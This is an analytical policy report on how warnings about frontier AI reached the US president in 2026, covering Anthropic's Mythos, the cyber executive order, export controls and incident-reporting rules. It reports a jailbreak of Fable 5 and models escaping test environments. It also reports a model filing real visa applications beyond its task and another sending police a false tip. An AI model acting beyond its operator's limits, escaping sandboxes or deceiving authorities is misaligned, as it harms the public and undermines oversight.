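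About a week before the announcement, Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two cybersecurity firms about the security of their models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes an April call on which Vance, alarmed partly by a White House briefing, told chief executives that such models could attack small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not cope. The two reports may be about the same call, although their lists of participants differ.

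Anthropic also used official channels. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* cites a company official, again unnamed, who said Anthropic had described the model's full abilities, in attack and defence, to senior officials across the government before the limited release. They included staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, and at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. If this account is right, the vice-president, the chief of staff, a Cabinet member and two technical agencies all knew about Mythos before the public did.

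### From the banks to the chief of staff

On Tuesday 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Most were already in Washington for other meetings. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. Bessent and Powell warned them about Mythos and similar models and urged them to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

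Bessent had a particular reason to listen, because financial institutions had told him that advanced models might expose the systems through which banks pay one another, as Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. The most important of these systems, the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the few private alternatives could not take over all of its traffic. Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, could see what a failure would mean without understanding software. The banks described a narrower danger than Anthropic did, but their concerns made Bessent an advocate for the warning in the Cabinet.

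On 17 April, ten days after the announcement, Wiles and Bessent met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the White House. A Trump adviser told Axios (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*) that people had been complaining and the matter had gone up to Wiles so she could hear Amodei out and "determine what is bullsh-t". Wiles is a political strategist who had rarely dealt with AI. The White House afterwards called the meeting introductory, productive and constructive.

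### When Trump heard

It is not known who first told Trump about Mythos, or when. The earliest firm evidence that he had heard of the danger is an interview that Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business taped with him on 14 April, according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026). Bartiromo told him that Bessent and Powell had called an emergency meeting with the banks over Anthropic's model, and asked whether he saw a systemic threat.

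Trump replied, "Not systemic, we'll work it out," according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026). He praised Bessent and then turned to Powell's expensive building works. When Bartiromo returned to the subject, he agreed that AI could "probably" undermine confidence in the banks and that there should be a "kill switch" for some AI agents. His answers don't show that he knew more than her question had told him. But the bank meeting had been in the news for four days, and his Treasury secretary had called it, so he may well have heard about it before.

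His next remarks are no clearer. On 17 April a reporter asked whether Anthropic had met officials at the White House. Trump said "Who?" and, when the reporter repeated the name, "I have no idea", according to Senate Democrats' *Donald Trump Speaks to Reporters After Air Force One Arrival* (2026). He had recently tried to ban the company from the whole government, so he is very unlikely to have forgotten it. Perhaps he misheard, or meant only that he did not know about the meeting. By 21 April he knew about it and told CNBC (2026) that Anthropic's people had visited a few days earlier and that "we had some very good talks with them".

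The evidence therefore gives only an upper limit on how long the news took to reach Trump. If specialists in the government knew sometime in February and Trump heard on 14 April, it took between 45 and 72 days. If Wiles or Vance told him after their own briefings, it took less. Counted from the public announcement, it took at most seven days. By Cynthia Grabo's stricter test, it is doubtful that he had been warned even by 14 April, because he dismissed the main point within a sentence.

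His first formal act was the executive order of 2 June, 49 days after the interview. By early May, officials had asked Anthropic to delay giving Mythos to more organisations, but this was a request to one company.

### Drafting the order

In late April the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, began negotiating with AI companies over a new executive order. *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that the office's lawyer asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements at the start of meetings, and that the order did not go through the usual process in which departments comment on a draft. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials from several departments negotiated over its wording for weeks. Both accounts may be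 right if only a few selected officials took part in the negotiations.

The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead in testing the models, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job themselves. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let it test models before release. According to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), its staff were ordered days later to take the announcement down, without explanation. Around the same time Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that future models might go through approval like new drugs. Wiles and others quickly contradicted him, and Hassett later said that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. Trump's trip to Beijing in mid-May took up more time.

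Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, according to unnamed officials quoted in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury was interfering in his work.

The resulting draft was mild. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), which two law professors wrote using a leaked copy, found that most of the draft told the government to improve its own defences. A company could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and could offer the government access for up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret networks, would lead the classified tests that set the threshold. The draft stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. On 20 May company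 executives read a paper copy in an office building beside the White House, and all appeared to agree with it.

### The call of 21 May

The White House had invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

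That evening Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, described David Sacks's role in the reversal. Sacks had given up his post as Trump's AI adviser in late March but still co-chaired PCAST. A senior White House official told them that Sacks had reviewed the order that week and seemed happy with it, but began to voice doubts on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". He argued that companies were already cooperating, and that reviews before release would slow them down and help China. He also feared that a later government would make the voluntary scheme compulsory.

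*Silicon override* (2026), citing three unnamed people, reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called. Musk denied this and said that he had spoken to Trump only after the president declined to sign. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Cai, Haslett and Wendler also heard that the delay was partly because some chief executives could not attend at such short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all going to send deputies. Sacks's call is the best supported explanation, because several outlets heard about it from White House officials, but every account of the call itself is anonymous.

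Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 56 days after the Mythos announcement and 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. It set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models and a Treasury-led clearing house for software flaws. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) called the signing a surprise. Wiles probably deserves some of the credit. According to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, she had taken charge of the officials trying to revive the order, one of whom told the magazine that settling the infighting mattered only "if it gets Trump to yes".

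The day after the signing, Senator Mark Warner told Bessent at a hearing that the order was a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change was to the deadline for creating the clearing house, which had been cut from 90 days to 30. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported the exchange. The early access period had also been cut, from 90 days in the leaked draft to 30 in the order, though companies had asked for 14. Bessent's reply is therefore hard to reconcile with the leaked draft, unless he was comparing the order with a later one.

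### Amazon's warning and the export controls

On 9 June, a week after the signing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, and told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon. Jassy also stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

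On Friday the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to respond. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, phoned Amodei "at the direction of President Trump", according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. In a letter just after 5 p.m., Lutnick barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5 without a licence. US export law treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everybody by 10 p.m. When Amodei phoned to say the letter would have this effect, Lutnick told him that was the aim.

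The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, so Jassy's call may have prompted the ban without being its main cause. Officials had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off the firm's access when the government asked.

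Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that the company thought it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA tested its changes and demanded more. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew all the controls in a letter dated 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. Trump had by then softened his view of the company, telling Axios in an interview posted on 19 June that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

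Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, defended Commerce's decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to CAISI. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He also said that no other department had reviewed the letter because the law did not require it. If CAISI evaluated the jailbreak before Lutnick acted, it had about a day to do so.

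### Who had influence

Reporters agree fairly well about who mattered, but most of what they know comes from anonymous sources who often belonged to one of the factions.

| | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | Called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy" | Had early briefings, took Jassy's call, pressed colleagues to hurry |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Publicly corrected Hassett | Met Amodei, led the effort to revive the order |
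| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Signed the letters that imposed and lifted the controls | Had little part in the order, acted against Anthropic on Trump's instructions |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Worked closely with Bessent, according to a White House spokeswoman | Ran the drafting, clashed with Bessent |
| David Sacks, outside adviser | Argued in public against regulation | Phoned Trump on 21 May |

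Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had little visible role. His office joined the technical talks in June, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* does not include him in its list of the people running AI policy that month. Influence depended on having a link to the subject and access to Trump. Bessent, for example, does not oversee AI testing, but bankers and technology executives trusted him, and he was with Trump at the G7 summit in France while the engineers negotiated in Washington.

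The factions also explain some of the contradictions. The officials who described Sacks's call as a betrayal had spent weeks on the order that he stopped. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that some administration officials thought the response to Mythos was an overreaction, and that one accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using a "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". The charge had some basis, since Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and its best reason to be in the White House was that its product was frightening.

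### How accurate the warnings were

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently in April and found it a "step up" over earlier models, which had already been improving fast. The institute found that Mythos "can exploit systems with weak security posture" and that more such models were likely to follow (Fortune, 2026).

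These findings support the core of what officials had heard, though they are narrower than Anthropic's own claim. Vance's fear for small-town banks and water plants closely fits the British finding about weakly defended systems. The danger to Fedwire is less certain, because the Federal Reserve presumably defends its payment system better than a small town defends its water plant. Sacks accepted that hackers would soon have such tools, including Chinese ones, and thought the government should respond by strengthening defences at once. That was reasonable on the evidence, and most of the order he stopped was meant to strengthen defences in this way.

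The warning became less accurate as it came to focus on one company, Anthropic. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, according to tests by OpenAI and the British institute, and OpenAI had released it to a wider group of partners. Kahn notes that the government examined OpenAI's expansion less closely than Anthropic's.

Much the same happened to Jassy's message in June. He had described one jailbreak and a danger common to all frontier models, but only the jailbreak led to action. Cybersecurity experts later told the government in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. Many specialists think that every current model can be jailbroken and that nobody knows how to prevent all jailbreaks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter also raised the danger of military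 intelligence in countries such as China and Russia using the models. Reports of Jassy's call don't mention this danger. The fear probably came from the NSA and the quarrel over the South Korean firm.

Still, CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate, so the company may have been too confident when it called the problem narrow. Jassy was also more credible than most executives, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the government punished the company.

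### The value and cost of a phone call

Informal contacts were fast. Bessent met the heads of the big banks on the day of the announcement, and Amodei was in Wiles's office ten days later, although the Pentagon had blacklisted his company. Jassy's warning about what Amazon's laboratory had found led to an order from Trump within three days of Fable's release. It was the fastest warning in these cases, and the response took a day at most. The official channels would probably have been slower. CAISI knew about Mythos before the public did, but it sits inside the Commerce Department, its experts do not necessarily see classified information, and in May it was unable to keep a page up on its website.

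Frazier and Rozenshtein argue against relying on such contacts. They call the May cancellation "policy by phone call" and complain that AI policy depends on whoever spoke to the president last. Sacks could have raised his objections at the official briefings he attended, in front of people able to answer them. Instead he took his objections to Trump alone, and the officials who had negotiated the text found out afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies he said the order would slow down, had supported it.

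The call did less damage than the headlines suggested. It delayed the order by 12 days and probably shortened the period for early access by two thirds. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, judged that the signed order mostly extended what companies were already doing, and the leaked draft would not have gone much further. Signing the draft on 21 May would not have prevented the confusion in June either, because it gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified tests. They would not have had to be ready until 20 July, almost six weeks after the release of Fable.

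Sacks's worry that voluntary review would become licensing also looks more justified in hindsight. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the government used export law to require a licence for two models. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route. Frazier and Rozenshtein had correctly warned in May that without a settled process the government would overreact to the next scare.

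The speed of the June decision was the most damaging part of the episode. Anthropic's customers, hundreds of millions of people by the company's count, lost a product for 19 days, and CAISI and the NSA did their detailed testing only after the ban. With a few more days of tests beforehand, Trump might have learned whether the same trick worked on OpenAI's and Google's models. That would have given him a reason either to restrict all of them or to let Anthropic repair Fable while it stayed online.

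## The US testing centre and the president's AI task force, 2026

The government staff best placed to run those extra tests worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. The centre, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Formally, a tester's finding therefore goes through the centre's director, the director of NIST and the commerce secretary before it reaches the White House.

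According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people consider the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend. But neither the government nor the companies are legally required to listen to the staff. No law sets out the centre's tasks, so a president could close it far more easily than they could close OSTP.

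Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes a two-year loan from a government technology fund, and the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that the British institute has between $80 million and $90 million. A bill before the House science committee would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that the House's spending rules allow.

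The centre cannot require companies to show it their models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the agreements did not provide for publishing the results. In May, the centre had to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

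Transformer also compared the documents that companies publish with new models. The documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, so this is better evidence of its low profile than of poor work.

### Directors who did not last

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which the administration was then fighting in court. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote in the same letter both that Fall had resigned and that the White House had reportedly ousted him. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director.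 The centre still had no permanent head in November.

These changes mattered because the director would normally take the centre's findings to more senior officials. When Lutnick banned Fable in June, Fall had reportedly heard a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days earlier. Transformer concluded that their results had little influence on the decision. Politico's list of the officials who weighed in, which Transformer repeats, includes Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler and three White House aides, but not Fall. He met Anthropic's engineers the Monday after the ban.

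Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. In the autumn the centre, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By 30 September NIST's page about its AI work, first published in 2017, was titled "Super intelligence".

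Specialists use "super intelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Officials now use it for any AI, including a program that fills in forms. A president who reads that a super intelligence has misbehaved can't tell from the wording how capable the system was. Johnson had the same kind of difficulty with "severe pandemic flu".

### What the June order created

Trump's order of 2 June gave most of the work of testing models for the White House to other agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can attack computer systems. A model that scores above a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and its developer may choose to give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

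The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as the companies that run power grids, rather than immediately before the public release. If Anthropic had used the arrangement for Mythos, the government's 30 days would have ended before the 12 firms in Project Glasswing got the model.

| Official | Role in the tests |
|---|---|
| Director of the NSA | Helps design the tests, decides which models count as covered |
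| Treasury secretary | Helps design the tests and the voluntary arrangement |
| Director of CISA | Helps design both, advises the NSA on its decisions |
| National cyber director and science adviser | Advise on the design and on the NSA's decisions |
| Director of NIST, for the commerce secretary | Advises on the design |
| President | None |

The commerce secretary was a late addition to the list of officials the other agencies had to consult. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that the draft Trump declined to sign in May left the secretary out.

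The order does not require anyone to tell the president what the tests find. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the order's purpose as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of risks, but the findings may go no further than the NSA's director and the officials who advise on the decision. Two of those officials, Cairncross and Kratsios, work for the president and could take a result to him. The National Security Council usually brings security threats to a president, but it has no part in the tests, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* by Horizon, which places technical experts in government jobs.

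The NSA was a reasonable choice for the lead because it has some of the government's best experts on breaking into computers and can handle results too sensitive to publish. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluating. CISA, another of the agencies in charge, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order came with no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the clearing house for software flaws.

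More seriously, the benchmark covers only hacking. CAISI's remit also includes biological weapons, but neither subject covers whether a model stays within its developer's limits. A model could score below the NSA's threshold and still do things nobody asked it to do, the problem that frightened the public over the summer.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. The officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its account.

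There is a case for the halt, because a detailed public report on what a model can attack may help an attacker choose a model. But the halt closed the indirect route to the president, in which journalists and members of Congress read a finding and ask him about it, though it did not stop anyone from showing Trump the results. His earliest known remarks on Mythos were answers to a television interviewer.

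Two weeks later Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios. He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd pointed out that CAISI had used its reports to show weaknesses in Chinese models. It had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, asked for a clear statement of the policy on access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). The U.S. Senate (2026) published their letter, which is addressed to Rubio, Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles, Kratsios and Cairncross, evidently because the senators could not tell which of the six was in charge.

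Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the White House had removed the centre's directors and blocked its reports, and requested answers by 1 September. He also quoted the administration's AI Action Plan, under which CAISI was to evaluate Chinese models for propaganda and publish the results "as appropriate". The centre had reportedly dropped this subject from its latest published evaluations.

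The same letter shows that the halt was incomplete. In July CAISI and the British institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Officials may have been more willing to publish bad news about a Chinese model than about an American one, although one exception is weak evidence for this.

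The voluntary arrangement also stayed secret. The White House settled its terms in August but had not released them by 10 September, CBS News reported. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued federal agencies for the documents, according to Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in the autumn Cairncross's office refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Environmental groups had to file a similar lawsuit to get the Garwin report. The government is still using this arrangement, and neither Congress nor the public can see how a finding is supposed to move through it.

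### Reporting informally to the White House

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, and the story does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Some people thought the change could help because staff who talk directly to the White House bypass the director of NIST and the commerce secretary, and may gain prominence and perhaps money. The events of June support this view. CAISI had tested Fable, but people with better access to Trump decided what to do about it. Britain's institute has similar access to its head of government because its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

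Critics feared that officials would alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. They had some reason to worry, because the White House had already removed one director partly because of his former employer and had stopped most of the reports. An official who wants a model released could ask a tester to describe a danger as "moderate", much as British ministers changed "extremely serious" to "serious" in 1989. With informal reporting, there might be no record of the request.

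The old arrangement did not protect the centre either, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and so has the same kind of divided loyalty that the British agriculture ministry had over beef. Moving closer to the White House would do little harm if the centre still published its results, because outsiders could compare them with what officials said. Without publication, only the testers would know whether their warning had reached the president in its original form, and the Associated Press's sources feared reprisals merely for discussing whom they report to.

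### The escapes and the accord of September

The danger that finally moved Trump to act on a larger scale became known mostly because companies disclosed it. After OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, Anthropic reported four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which its own models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic said that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment onto the internet in August.

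Public anxiety grew with each report, and some people called for companies to slow down. On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of leading companies for a meeting and lunch on AI in the East Room of the White House, and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing", ABC News reported, and called the accord "morally binding".

It is not clear who signed. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by the software company Emergent, lists Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, but Emergent's news page is careless with dates. The Next Web reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Emergent, the signers endorsed independent audits and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats. By November the administration had not explained how it would check that they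 kept their word.

The meeting took place eight to thirteen weeks after the OpenAI incident ended. It is unknown when Trump heard about the incident, so the delay cannot be divided into the time the warning took to reach him and the time he took to respond. He had almost certainly heard about it by the end of September, since leaders from 20 countries had issued a joint statement about such incidents eight days earlier. Trump invited the people who knew most about the escapes. Their companies had caused several of them, and the accord left those companies to police themselves.

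### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four is a scientist. The force reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

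This is the clearest route AI warnings have had to a president. Clayton's office prepares the president's daily intelligence briefing, and he coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Results from the classified tests therefore have a plausible way to reach Trump, which the June order did not provide. Findings from CAISI have a less direct route, because the centre is outside the intelligence agencies and Clayton would have to know to ask for them.

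*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice-president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members. It does not name Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, whose predecessor was also left off the first coronavirus task force in January 2020. Kratsios is still involved, however. Emergent reports that he attended the force's meeting in mid-November, and he co-chairs the council writing its main technical study.

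The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120 days, so the report is due by 12 February 2027. At the pace the UN panel cited, AI agents will by then be able to complete software tasks one and a half to two times as long as those they could complete when the period began.

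At the same meeting the force asked PCAST to assess AI risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability", which covers whether people can keep a model within limits and who answers for it when they can't.

Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The council has plenty of computing experience, because several members run large computing companies, but it started without a biologist. The most awkward area is accountability, since Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin of Google would be advising the president on how accountable companies like theirs should be. The council can make up for some of this by taking evidence from outside.

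Time is also short. Public meetings require advance notice, so PCAST would have to announce one by 28 January to approve its report there before the task force's deadline.

### How laboratories are to report incidents

In early October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by models it was testing. It had told one model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

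The task force responded by warning all AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It told them to disclose incidents immediately, and at its first meeting it assigned Michael to design a system for laboratories to alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The Philadelphia case shows that an order to report immediately may achieve little. The model sent its tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. Reporting within an hour of noticing would have shortened the delay by a week or two at most. Only better monitoring inside the company would have shortened the rest, because nobody at Anthropic yet knew there was anything to report.

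On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for what they call a "super intelligence control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions, without instruction, that compromise the limits set by its operator. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The AI is the source of the incident, unlike in an ordinary cyber incident, where a computer system is the target. Misbehaviour that an attacker tricks the model into does not count, so most jailbreaks fall outside the definition. The visa applications appear to fall within it.

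The distinction should help a president, who would otherwise hear about a hacker's trick and a model acting on its own in much the same words, even though they call for different responses.

The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, events that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They ask companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Over several years, such reports could show which failures recur, the sort of evidence the UN panel lacked when it declined to put a probability on losing control of AI.

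An engineer with a runaway agent would have several places to call, because the three agencies have opened channels while Michael is building his. Nobody has published a rule for which incidents should go on to the president. Without one, somebody will have to decide case by case whether to tell him about 20 useless visa applications, and may also have to judge a near-miss that matters far more but has had no publicity.

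Companies also have reason to keep quiet, because a candid report records what engineers knew and when. Hoefer notes that such a report would be as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer as to a safety researcher. In mid-November, according to Emergent, the force advised agencies to limit the liability of companies that report serious incidents, for at least the next 12 months. This is a sharp change from October's threats, and it makes sense if the main problem is that companies hide incidents they know about. It offers less to a company that has not noticed what its models are doing, and it cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing.

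Michael was still working on the reporting protocol with the companies at that meeting. As of early December 2026, neither the protocol nor PCAST's study appears to be public, and the task force's own report is due in ten weeks.

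## The AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister, November 2026

On Sunday 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier AI for the British government, sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter. It told him that companies were using AI to build their next AI models, and that the technology might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham published the letter the next day and read its main conclusion aloud to a committee of MPs. The American testing centre had no comparable access to the US president, and officials had stopped it from publishing most of its results.

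### From taskforce to institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began as a taskforce on the most capable AI models, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million to spend. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to Sunak as well as to the technology secretary. Hogarth had recently published an essay urging governments to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit.

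The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified testing models inside government by saying that some tests bear on national security and require very sensitive knowledge, and that ministers could not make good rules for a technology they did not understand. The government wanted to avoid being "caught off guard" by progress in AI. The institute would provide evidence but have no regulatory powers.

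The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its directors formally answer to the science secretary. The American centre has a similar place in the Commerce Department, but the British body grew faster. According to the institute's *Fourth progress report*, it had more than 30 technical researchers before the Seoul summit of May 2024 and had made Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, its chief technology officer. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is about eight times the American centre's.

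People also moved between the institute and Downing Street. Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, made Leung his AI adviser in 2025, while she kept her job at the institute. She replaced Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. Henry de Zoete, the director who signed the letter to Burnham, had been Sunak's own adviser on AI. These links probably did more than the institute's formal position to get its warnings read.

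In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national defence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, arguing that frontier models bring their own security weaknesses into military systems. Others worried that the institute would neglect the question of whether people could keep control of AI, but that does not seem to have happened. In a letter to Parliament that year, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, cited Bengio's international report in support of his view that the risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and the institute's 2026 letter was mostly about control.

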